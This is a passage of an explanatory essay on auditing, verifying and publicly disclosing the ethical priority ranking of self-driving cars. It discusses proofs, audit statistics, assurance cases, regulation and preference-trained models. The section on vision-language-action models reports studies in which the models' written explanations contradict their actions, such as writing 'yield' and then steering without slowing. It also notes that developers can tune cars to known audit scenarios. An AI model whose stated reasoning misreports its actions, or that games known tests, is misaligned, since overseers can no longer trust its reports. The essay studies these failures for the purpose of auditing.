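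Suppose a developer ranks a cyclist's clearance first and the planner follows that ranking exactly. If the cameras place the cyclist 30 centimetres further away than she is, the planner picks a path that leaves 1.5 metres in its calculations but only 1.2 metres on the road. To a bystander, the car seems to put saving time ahead of her safety, although the developer ranked them the other way round.

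Other perception errors do result from a decision. In a draft of *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, the computer scientists Menon and Alexander point out that a more sensitive detector misses fewer objects but makes the car brake more often for "phantom" ones, which can also cause a collision. For example, a car might react to a possible cyclist once its detector is 50 percent sure. If the developer raises the threshold to 80 percent to give passengers a smoother ride, the planner no longer considers a cyclist whom the detector rates at 60 percent, even though clearance is still the top rule.

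Separate modules can also conflict. In a car whose emergency brake can override the planner, the planner may respond to a swerving cyclist by steering across the line while the brake module starts to stop the car in its lane. Removing a module also changes the ranking the car actually follows. Menon and Alexander cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car misidentified and killed a pedestrian after the company had removed emergency braking. According to US accident investigators, Uber removed it to make the car drive less erratically.

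The planner may only approximate the declared order, because weights used in place of a strict order can match it at one moment and not the next. A network trained on recordings of human drivers may never have been given the declared order in any form.

### Proving obligations on a model

Developers can start checking before the car exists by modeling its decision software mathematically and proving properties of the model. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, whose logic derives obligations from numerical values, wrote a program that does this automatically. The program determines whether the model has a given obligation, but not whether the car will meet it.

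Every move from one state of the model to the next has a weight, and a formula combines the weights along a course of events into one value, for example the shortest time to a collision at any point. The program then works in three steps:

1. For each action available now, find the best and the worst value it could lead to.
2. Discard any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst value.
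3. Check whether all the remaining actions guarantee the result in question. If they do, the car has an obligation to bring it about.

Here is the cyclist example with invented values, where higher is better:

| Action | Worst value | Best value | Guarantees a 1.5-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 75 | 80 | yes |
| Pass wide | 70 | 98 | yes |
| Pass narrowly | 0 | 60 | no |

The program discards the narrow pass because its best value, 60, is below the worst value of following. The other two actions both keep the gap, so the car has an obligation to keep it. The car also has permission to cross the line, because one of those two actions does. If the developer adds a bonus for passing inside the lane, raising the narrow pass's best value to 76, the program can no longer discard it, and the obligation to keep the gap disappears.

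The highway controller that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested came with an older proof that no cars would collide if every car used it. They dropped that assumption, so the car had no duty to avoid collisions permanently. Even a much weaker obligation failed, which required the car to make sure that there is never a collision, on the condition that there never is one. This obligation can fail because the condition only limits which courses of events the program compares, and other drivers can still hit the car. The program could confirm only that the car can get onto the highway, that it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and that at least one possible future contains no collision.

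All these results depend on the diagram, its weights and the behaviour it allows other drivers. They cover only the part of the software that decides whether to merge or yield, not the part that turns "yield" into a certain pressure on the brakes. In this logic, an agent that always takes a best action meets all its obligations, so the proof applies to a real car only if the car also always takes a best action.

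A car has a duty only while it can guarantee the result, so its obligations can also lapse. Suppose the car ought to slow down now to keep the gap two seconds later, but doesn't. By then it may have no action left that guarantees the gap, and therefore no duty to keep it. An auditor who checks only that later moment will find no breach, so the auditor also has to check the moment when the car could still have slowed down.

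In the revised version of their paper, Menon and Alexander report that engineers have long considered it infeasible to verify a whole system as complex as a car. The works they cite for this date from 1995 to 2009, and tools have improved since. Better tools don't remove their other objection, because a proof shows only that software matches its specification. If the specification sets the safe gap at 0.9 metres, a fully verified car will pass a cyclist at 0.9 metres, even if that is too close.

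### Auditing drives past a cyclist

An auditor can score real drives, which include everything the model leaves out. The auditor applies the published violation scores to the path the car took and to the paths it could have taken, then checks whether the car chose the one that the declared order puts first. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), by Gros and three co-authors, recommends tests of this kind for trained systems, such as checking whether the car stops for pedestrians at crosswalks.

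Most drives reveal little about the ranking, because two candidate rankings can be distinguished only in encounters where they recommend different actions. Suppose the company has declared that the car puts clearance from cyclists first, staying on its side of the line second and avoiding delay third. In an ordinary encounter, the car can follow the cyclist, pass wide or pass narrowly. In a swerve encounter, the cyclist moves out too close for the car to stop, the oncoming lane is empty, and the car can keep full clearance only by crossing the line.

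| Ranking, highest first | Ordinary encounter | Swerve encounter |
|---|---|---|
| clearance, line, delay | follow | cross the line |
| line, clearance, delay | follow | stay in the lane |
| clearance, delay, line | pass wide | cross the line |

A car that follows cyclists in a million ordinary encounters may still rank the painted line above their safety. Ruling that out requires swerve encounters. Under the three orders missing from the table, a car never follows the cyclist in the ordinary encounter. A car that reliably follows there and crosses the line in the swerve encounter therefore fits only the declared order of the six.

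Next, the auditor needs to know how many swerve encounters are enough. Let p be the true share of them in which the car breaches the declared order by staying in its lane. The chance of seeing no breach in n independent encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence, the auditor finds the breach rate p at which the chance of seeing no breach in n encounters falls to 5 percent. This rate is close to 3/n. After 1,000 swerve encounters without a breach, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the breach rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the rate were higher, an audit of this size would find at least one breach more than 95 times in 100. A single breach in those 1,000 encounters would raise the limit to about 0.47 percent.

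Whether 0.3 percent is a good limit depends on the size of the fleet. If its cars meet a million cyclists a day and one in 500 encounters involves a swerve like this (an invented figure), there are 2,000 swerve encounters a day, and a fleet that passed the audit could still breach the ranking in six of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor needs about three million swerve encounters without a breach, which would take about four years to collect at 2,000 a day. The company will almost certainly have changed the software by then, and strictly speaking, each change that affects driving restarts the count.

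A simulator can produce swerve encounters much faster, but the calculation assumes that they are independent. If an auditor runs 100 different scenarios ten times each and the software responds the same way every time, the audit contains only 100 independent encounters, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 percent. Gros and co-authors cite a planner that its developers tested in simulation on four use cases with 309 variations. Even if all 309 were independent and none went wrong, the failure rate could be as high as 1 percent. Auditors should keep their scenarios secret, because a developer who knows them can tune the car to pass.

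The measurements can also mislead. If the cameras misplaced the cyclist by 30 centimetres and the auditor takes the gap from the car's own log, a pass that was too close will look compliant. A roadside camera or a second set of sensors would catch the error. The auditor can replay a breach in simulation, giving the planner the cyclist's true position. If the car now crosses the line, perception was at fault, but if it still stays in its lane, the planner isn't following the declared order. The auditor should also judge the car by what it could have known at the time, since a cyclist who swerves at the last instant can make a reasonable decision look like a breach.

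### A structured argument for the whole design

Even a large audit can't cover every situation, and it doesn't show whether the developer will notice when the car's behaviour changes. Safety engineers deal with such gaps by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Menon and Alexander adapt the format to ethics by taking four principles from UK defence standards and replacing the safety requirements with ethical ones. The developer has to define those requirements, preserve their intent when breaking them down into technical detail, show that the car satisfies them, and deal with any later behaviour that conflicts with them.

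For the cyclist car, the main claims and some possible evidence might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The engineers followed professional standards | audit records, a code of conduct |
| The ranking is complete and suits the place of use | traffic law, public consultation, the reasons for putting clearance first |
| The design carries out the ranking | a trail from "clearance first" to the 1.5-metre gap, the detector threshold and the brakes |
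| The finished car satisfies the ranking | proofs on the model, results of the swerve audit |
| The developer will catch later departures | monitoring on the road, a new audit after each update |

The third claim does the most to keep the operative ranking consistent with the declared one. A team that raised the detector threshold for a smoother ride would have to explain how the new setting serves a ranking that puts clearance first. Without an assurance case, the team might never be asked for that explanation.

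Menon and Alexander place a "risk profile" between the ethical position and the technical requirements. It states which risks the developer accepts to reduce others. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 10 per ten million passes and the passenger's is 4. A profile based on equal improvement might cut both by 2, to 8 and 2. One based on equal outcomes might leave the passenger's risk at 4 and cut the cyclist's to 4. The profile may also have to cover people who aren't near the car. Menon and Alexander mention a traffic jam that delays an ambulance several streets away. A car that follows a cyclist for 20 minutes could cause such a jam.

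UK law requires a system's overall risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander note that several designs can meet this standard while dividing the risk differently. A developer who claims only to comply with the law therefore hasn't said who bears the risk.

In the process around the case, if tests show that the car doesn't meet its ethical requirements, the developers return to the stage where they set those requirements. If new behaviour on the road conflicts with the requirements, they go back further and reconsider which norms apply there. Serious doubts about the engineers' professional conduct can stop the project altogether.

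Menon and Alexander offer a template but leave the construction of representative risk profiles to later work, so their paper is not evidence that the method improves a real car. The company writes its own case and can pick favorable evidence, so an outside reviewer is important. The template sets no ethical standard beyond compliance with human rights law, so a developer could write a case that fully meets it for a ranking that most cyclists would reject.

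### Why learned drivers are harder to check

An engineer who finds a breach in a rule-based planner can look up the rule and correct it, but a neural network may have no such rule. Gros and co-authors conclude that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is badly suited to carrying explicit values. They argue that a network without a stated ethical goal may put efficiency or convenience above safety without anyone realising. If some drivers in the training data squeezed past cyclists, the developer can't simply delete what the network learned from them, because the network has blended those examples with all the others. After a crash, nobody can give a court a clear account of the network's decision.

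Their main example is GAIA-1, a model with over 9 billion parameters that the British company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. It isn't a very good example because, by their own description, GAIA-1 generates driving videos rather than deciding how to drive. They also grant that people still choose a learned system's training data, goal and tests. Their strongest point is that learned systems are harder to correct. A developer who wants to give cyclists ten centimetres more room can change one number in a rulebook, but would have to retrain a network and then test whether anything else had changed.

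Gros and co-authors propose a hybrid system. Neural networks recognise objects and predict how they will move, and a separate layer of explicit rules and models picks the action using a published ethical formula. Engineers would be responsible for the quality of the recognition and prediction, and regulators could oversee the formula. This restores a ranking that people can read and edit. Gros and co-authors acknowledge that experts have to write the rules by hand, that keeping the rules consistent is laborious, and that the computation grows quickly with the number of rules. The rule layer also relies entirely on the networks' output. If the networks miss the cyclist, the layer can't apply the clearance rule, so the developer still needs the audit.

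### Training on human preferences

Developers can also keep the learned driver and train it on people's judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head*, a paper from August 2026, shows how much the result can differ from a declared ranking. Its software takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can hold course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers used 200 of these scenarios and set aside 40 for testing. Each scenario was described by 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction.

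A codebook defined the correct utilitarian action as the one that hits the fewest pedestrians, and the correct Kantian action as always holding course, because the car must not use people as a means. Two raters from a college population, who had studied neither theory, then compared pairs of actions and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned to predict their choices and supplied 70 percent of the score that the software tried to maximise, with fixed safety terms making up the rest. The default settings left out a further term that penalises casualties directly, so the main training signal came from the raters rather than the declared rule.

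The Kantian version learned to hold course every time. This shows only that the training ran properly, because a program that ignored the road would do equally well. The utilitarian version matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). It never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have got about half of them right. When the researchers removed the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. The comparison is loose because it sets a peak against a final test score, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it.

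According to the paper, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and the software learned this preference "faithfully". But the caption of one of its graphs attributes the divergence to a reward model that overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. If the first explanation is right, the car follows a human ranking that the developer failed to declare, whereas under the second it follows no one's ranking. Comparing the software's actions with the raters' own choices in new scenarios would help to decide between them. The experiment provides almost no evidence about what the public prefers, because it had only two raters and no figures survive on how consistently people applied the codebook. The researchers admit these limits. They had written down the right answers beforehand, so they could see that the software had gone wrong, which is a good reason to declare a ranking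 even when the car learns from people.

### When a car writes its own explanation

Some recent driving systems produce written reasons for their actions. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short text about what it is going to do and why, and then produces a path. The text might read "staying behind the cyclist because the solid line forbids passing". Two studies from 2026 suggest that an auditor should not take such text as a statement of the car's ranking without further tests.

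In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning influences the path it plans. They let four models write their reasoning, altered it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right") and had each model plan again from the same images. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They then compared the remaining change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

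NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most strongly, with its path moving by 19 percent of the camera effect. The researchers call the link weak, but the path shifted by an average of about 0.64 metres, more than the 0.6 metres of clearance that separate a safe pass from the narrow one in the cyclist example. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to whether there was any meaningful text than to its content. Rewriting AutoVLA's decision moved its path by 8 to 10 percent of the camera effect, and deleting the text moved it by 19 to 26 percent.

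The researchers also checked whether the unedited texts at least describe the path correctly. On one set of test drives, when AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The method may explain part of that poor result, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's text can therefore be used to predict fairly well where the car will go, though it apparently explains the reasons poorly.

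In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) checked their model's outputs for contradictions at each step from scene to path. To pass, an output had to describe the scene correctly, give a justification that fit the description, name a manoeuvre that fit the justification, and produce a path that fit both. Only 27.7 percent of outputs passed every check before reinforcement learning. Training for accurate paths alone raised this to 43.4 percent. Rewarding consistency as well raised it to 61.4 percent and reduced path accuracy by less than 5 percent.

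In one test, researchers edited a cyclist into the road. The model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The model trained for consistency braked. But across 66 scenes with such artificial hazards, that model got both the reasoning and the path right in only 7.6 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. These percentages apparently represent five scenes and three, far too few to show that one model is better.

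Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the consistency, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the check. But the critic that rewarded the model during training was also trained on Gemini's labels, so some of the improvement may only reflect a closer match to Gemini's judgments. The paths were predictions on recorded scenes, and no car drove them. Foutter and colleagues also point out that even a perfectly consistent text doesn't prove that the model used it. The model may calculate the path without using the text, even if the stated reasons are plausible.

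An auditor can still treat the car's written explanation as a hypothesis. If the explanation gives the solid line as the reason for following the cyclist, the auditor can edit the camera images to show a dashed line that permits passing, then run the model again. A car that ranks clearance first, then the line, then delay should now pass the cyclist with a wide gap. If it keeps following, the line wasn't the reason. The auditor has to check the new path as well as the new text, because Manalu and colleagues found that when they removed an object from the images, the models stopped mentioning it but didn't always drive in line with their revised reasoning.

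## Publishing the ranking and what it achieves

An auditor can check whether a car follows its declared ranking only if the company has stated the ranking precisely enough to tell when the car breaks it. "Safety first" is too vague, because a company can say it about almost any drive. A bare list of rules in order is also too vague, because it doesn't specify how large a safe gap is or how much risk is allowed.

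### What a usable disclosure contains

For the car behind the cyclist, one page would hold the main points. The entries here are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rules and scores | Clearance: centimetres short of a 1.5-metre gap. Line: metres driven over a solid line. Delay: seconds lost. |
| Order | Clearance, then line, then delay |
| Ties | A clearance shortfall of up to 5 cm counts as zero. |
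| Gaps | Comfort and energy use are unranked against each other. The current software puts comfort first. |
| Risk limit | An injury risk of up to 2 in ten million per pass counts as zero. The estimates come from the company's simulator. |
| Who chose | Parliament made the rule about the line. The company's safety board set the gap, the order and the limits after consulting cyclists' groups. |
| Reasons | Cyclists have no bodywork to protect them, and the car brings the risk. |
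| Evidence | An outside auditor found no breach in 1,000 swerve encounters with software version 8.2. |

People can use the entry on who made each choice to find out where to complain. A cyclist who objects to the rule about the line has to persuade a legislator, while one who thinks 1.5 metres is too little can write to the company. The version number matters because an update can immediately invalidate the evidence.

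The page should also state the consequences of the ranking, since few readers will work them out. For example, the car may follow a cyclist for 20 minutes on a winding road with no legal place to pass. A company that is unwilling to publish such a consequence should probably reconsider its ranking.

If a neural network chooses the car's path, the company may have no list of rules to publish. The page should then give the ranking the company trained the network to follow, the departures from that ranking that an audit found, and how the company selected the recordings.

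### One ranking, four readers

Before the trip starts, passengers mostly need to know how the ranking will affect their ride, so that they can take another car if they object. The app could tell them that the car stays behind cyclists unless it can pass legally with 1.5 metres to spare, and that this often causes delays on the coast road. The car will also pull into an empty oncoming lane to keep clear of a cyclist who swerves, and the app should say so because this shifts a little risk to the passenger.

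A pedestrian waiting to cross on the far side of the road has probably not read the published ranking, so the useful information has to come from the car. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a report by a committee of researchers and industry experts, recommends displays on the outside of the vehicle to show people that the car has detected them and what it is about to do. For instance, light strips could change from cool to warm colours as an obstacle gets closer. A display could warn the pedestrian that the car is about to pull out around the cyclist, but it couldn't show how the car would choose if both were in its way. Pedestrians' associations can read about that choice on the public page and object on behalf of people who never read it.

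A regulator needs much more detail, preferably in a form a computer can run. It needs the complete rulebook, the detector thresholds, the source of the risk estimates and the audit results, including failures. The regulator can then test every company's ranking on the same hundred encounters and see which cars would pass at 1.4 metres and which would wait.

A court starts from a single event. Suppose the cyclist swerves, and the car crosses the line and scrapes an oncoming van that it detected late. To establish whether the car followed its declared order, the court needs the version of the ranking in force that day, the sensor log, and the scores the car gave to staying in its lane and to crossing. The court must decide separately whether the order and the limits were reasonable, which the van driver's lawyer will probably dispute. The company knows its disclosure can be challenged in this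 way, so it has a reason to keep the text vague unless the law forces it to be specific.

### Recommendations from European experts

In September 2020, 14 independent experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its 20 recommendations have no legal force, but two come close to normative transparency. One is that manufacturers and operators should make the logic behind "sensitive decisions" explainable to the public. The other is that people should be able to get understandable explanations of how the car reached a decision and what justified it, particularly after it has harmed someone. The experts don't list the sensitive decisions, so a manufacturer could call passing a cyclist routine, though the cyclist would surely consider it sensitive.

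The group also settles part of the ranking itself. A car may break a traffic rule for safety if it can explain why, and the courts then judge whether the reason was good enough. Comfort and efficiency never count as a reason. Crossing the solid line to avoid a swerving cyclist could therefore be acceptable, but crossing it to save 18 seconds could not. A manufacturer also may not offset an increase in physical harm with less congestion or a better environmental record. The experts apply this test to each new model or update, not to a company's whole fleet, so a manufacturer can't use a safer model to make up for a more harmful one.

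The experts suggest using automated cars to reduce existing inequalities between road users. Suppose cyclists account for 5 percent of the time people spend on the road but 15 percent of the deaths. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists and give them more room, even if other road users get less, as long as the total harm to those others doesn't rise. The experts insist that this corrects an inequality and doesn't value a cyclist's safety more highly than anyone else's. If cyclists' share of deaths fell to 5 percent, the experts' reasoning would no longer justify the extra room, but a developer who ranks cyclists first on principle would still have a reason to give it. A disclosure should therefore include the reason for the rule as well as the rule itself.

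The recommendations on dilemmas are weaker. The experts treat a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash as acceptable by default if the car had followed their principles up to that point and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. They want researchers, policymakers and manufacturers to "reassure the general public" and involve it in a debate. The debate is a good idea, but people can't check the reassurance if nobody has stated the car's preference order.

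*Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2022) proposes turning such recommendations into engineering by starting from a single function of the car and using checklists and flowcharts to connect it to the relevant recommendations. A disclosure could also be organised by function, so that a cyclist could look under "overtaking" instead of reading the whole rulebook. Fossa and colleagues admit that starting from single functions may miss problems that arise between them, such as a conflict between steering and emergency braking.

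Lütge and colleagues take a narrower view of transparency, valuing it only as a way to achieve other things, such as privacy and accountability. They want legislators to decide which fundamental rights come first when rights conflict, because no technology can maximise all of them for everybody. People whom voters can remove would then set the most important part of the ranking. The committee also asks companies to justify in writing how many seconds they allow a driver to take back control. This is normative transparency for a single number, and companies could justify the gap their cars leave a cyclist in the same way.

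For the details of transparency, the committee refers to a draft of IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE completed in 2021. The standard grades a system's transparency from level 0 to level 5, separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a situation they describe. A passenger in a level 4 car could ask what it would do if a cyclist swerved beside a solid line, and learn which rule comes first. However, the standard defines transparency mainly as information about the causes of a system's behaviour, so a truthful answer could be just "because the cyclist swerved". The standard is also voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

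### What regulators ask for in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. They consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding instrument, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Carmakers in China, the EU, Japan, the United States and elsewhere support them. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more likely for countries that approve vehicles under the UN's 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

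GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists the evidence of safety that the rules require: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the drafts relied on these more than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It could do so without telling the public whether its cars rank obeying the law above saving the passenger time. But a safety case is a natural place for such a ranking, because it already connects broad claims to evidence.

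Britain has come closer to listing values. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. Ministers must take it into account when they authorise a car and when they report each year on how the national fleet has performed. The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten principles, including that self-driving cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably, minimise harm when risks arise, and interact safely with vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

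The draft does not rank these principles. When the cyclist swerves, the principle about traffic law favours staying in the lane, while those about harm and vulnerable road users favour crossing the line. A company could defend either choice by citing a principle. The general standard of a "careful and competent" human driver also gives little guidance, since careful people disagree about whether to cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist.

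The Department for Transport considered a principle on explainability but left it out because it thought other parts of the rules were a better place for it. Ministers can still reverse this decision. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

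One of the ten principles is that any data a company uses from human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and obedient to traffic rules. A network trained on recordings of such drivers should be less likely to learn to roll through stop signs. The principle therefore influences the learned ranking through the training data, even though nobody has to write the ranking down.

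The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, prescribe a small part of the preference order. If a car can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics, which matches the German statute. It also may not give people outside the car less protection than people inside. These two requirements apply only in rare emergencies, so manufacturers still decide how to balance a cyclist's space against a passenger's time in everyday driving.

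### What companies publish

Robotaxi companies can publish safety results without publishing a ranking. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo reported that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. They also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using Waymo's data, found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury.

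Figures like these don't show why the groups fare differently. If human drivers had 100 injury crashes with pedestrians and 100 with cyclists, Waymo's rates would imply 8 and 18. The cars might give pedestrians priority, cyclists might be harder to predict, or the gap might be due to chance because the numbers are small. A stated ranking would let outsiders test the first explanation.

At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, stated a ranking in passing in an interview with the magazine Car and Driver. He argued that if a car can be certain of saving one person, it should save the one inside. He reasoned that a car that sacrifices its passenger to spare people on the road can't know what will happen to them next, but it has a good chance of protecting the passenger.

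The press reported that Mercedes cars would put their occupants first, and many readers were appalled. Daimler, the parent company, replied that a magazine had misquoted a Mercedes manager. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives against each other, and that favouring one person over another would be illegal in Germany.

The denial did not state the everyday ranking, including how much room a Mercedes gives a cyclist. Von Hugo's argument also should have been considered more carefully, because it depends on probabilities that he had no chance to give. Saving the passenger when the alternative has a 90 percent chance of saving nobody is a different policy from saving the passenger whatever the odds. When a ranking is given in one line without its limits, people can easily assume the worst version of it.

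### Whether disclosure earns acceptance

Carmakers also have reason to be cautious because buyers may reject a ranking even if they think it is right. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys about cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their own passengers. Most questions used a scale from 0 (complete rejection) to 100 (complete approval), or something similar.

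| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | With a family member on board, how likely are you to buy each kind of car? | 19 for one that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
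| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between several programs? | The self-sacrificing one got 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement stayed below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government regulates this choice? | 21 with regulation, 59 without |

The scores for buying and for dividing points are medians, so half the respondents gave a lower figure. People approved of the self-sacrificing car and were happy for others to drive one, but preferred a more protective car for themselves. In the first survey, 67 percent expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise deaths. A company that published "passengers first" might therefore please its customers but surprise many other people.

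Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law imposing the self-sacrificing program could lead to more deaths than it prevented if buyers stayed away. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and the program would prevent another 10. If the law delayed the cars by one year, the program would take a century to make up for the lost lives. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is plausible because crashes that force such a choice are rare.

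The surveys are weaker evidence about publishing an everyday ranking. The respondents were Americans paid 25 cents each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they don't represent the population. They answered in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warn that opinion may shift. Most importantly, the questions were about dying for strangers. A passenger who refuses to do that may still accept losing 20 seconds to give a cyclist more room. Robotaxi passengers also commit to a single trip rather than to keeping a car for ten years.

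*Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) describes a British project on more ordinary priorities, which surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Safety, legality and trust mattered most to participants, and cost mattered least. There was broad support for a rule that the bus should never take risks to save time or money, and for protecting all road users equally.

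Those answers would be good publicity but would work poorly as rules, because all driving carries some risk and a bus that never took any to save time could not run. Workshop participants also felt strongly that the bus must always obey traffic rules, whereas survey respondents preferred it to break a rule if that would avoid an injury. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the situations differently, and propose showing them simulated drives. A published ranking with worked examples might clear up the same confusion, because everyone would be judging the same situations.

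There is a little evidence that explanation helps. The Department for Transport reports that people in workshops the British government commissioned at three locations became more supportive of the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it demanded more than average driving. That discussion was about how safe the cars should be, not whose interests come first, and people may react differently when told that a car will make them wait.

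A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would see only a car's safety record, the second would also see its ranking, and the third would see the ranking together with an auditor's report that the car follows it. Participants would say whether they trusted the car, would ride in it, and would share a road with it. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people per group. The Bonnefon surveys can't replace this experiment, because none compared people who knew a car's ranking with people who didn't.

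Lower sales wouldn't prove that disclosure had failed, because Kulicki's team wanted the public to be able to accept or reject a car's values. A customer who reads the ranking and decides not to buy the car has rejected them.

### Road users who take advantage

If people know that a car will always give way, some will step in front of it. Lütge and colleagues list this among the threats to automated cars. They say jaywalking may increase because people know the cars keep a safe distance, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around them.

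*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2018) models an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. On most streets the driver wins, because the pedestrian can't be sure that the driver will stop. If an automated car always stops, pedestrians can cross at will, and such cars may become a slow way to travel through busy districts.

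A small calculation shows where publication comes in. Let b be the benefit of crossing now, L the loss from being hit, and p the chance that the car doesn't stop. A pedestrian who thinks only of these will step out if

p × L < b, or p < b/L.

Suppose crossing now saves 20 seconds, and the pedestrian would wait 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to avoid being hit. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 2 in a million. The pedestrian would wait if human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, but would cross in front of an automated car that fails once in a million times.

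Pedestrians, though, act on their estimate of p, not its true value. Someone who guesses 1 in 100,000 will wait until the company publishes the real figure. Publication can therefore encourage people to step out, but mostly while the cars are new, because regular pedestrians will learn the priority from a few weeks of watching the cars stop.

Secrecy is also an unattractive way to keep people from stepping into the road. It works only as long as they fear that the car might hit them, and a developer can hardly defend a ranking by saying that the public must not find out how safe it is. Cities can use crossings, barriers and fines instead. Companies can help by publishing the limits of a promise such as "pedestrians first" along with the promise itself. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard travels about 14 metres before it stops, even if it reacts instantly, so it can't stop in time for someone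 who steps out 10 metres ahead.

The cyclist has less to exploit in a published ranking. A rider who knows that the car will stay behind can take the middle of the lane and ignore the queue of traffic. This would annoy the car's passengers, but a company that ranks a cyclist's clearance above passengers' time has already decided that the passengers should wait.

### Trade secrets

Companies may object that a ranking is valuable intellectual property. The objection is reasonable for much of the software, such as the method for predicting that a cyclist is about to swerve, which may have taken years to develop. It is much less convincing for the statement that the car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres, because a competitor could measure that distance with a roadside camera, and copying it would not harm cyclists.

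Tesla's recall report on its rolling stop function, for example, gave the conditions under which the car would roll through a junction without revealing to competitors how to build a network that recognises a stop sign.

Some information, including the auditor's test scenarios, should stay out of the public version, but regulators can see it in confidence. Lütge and colleagues suggest that each country consider appointing a body that may examine a car's code and data after a fatal crash. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* accepts that companies may sometimes share information extracted from sensitive crash data instead of the data themselves.

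Companies probably worry more about liability and bad press than about imitation. If disclosure is voluntary, the first company to admit that it tolerates an injury risk of 2 in ten million per pass will look worse than a rival that tolerates 5 in ten million but doesn't say so. A law requiring all companies to publish the same figure in the same units would remove this disadvantage of being candid and shift the bad press to the rival.

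### People who can't opt out

A cyclist who shares the road with an automated car hasn't agreed to anything, unlike the passenger who chose to get in. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* discusses a similar problem with data, since pedestrians can't realistically refuse to let a passing car's cameras record them. It proposes street signs, sounds or messages that warn people when they enter an area where this happens, and mentions alternative routes among the options that people should learn about.

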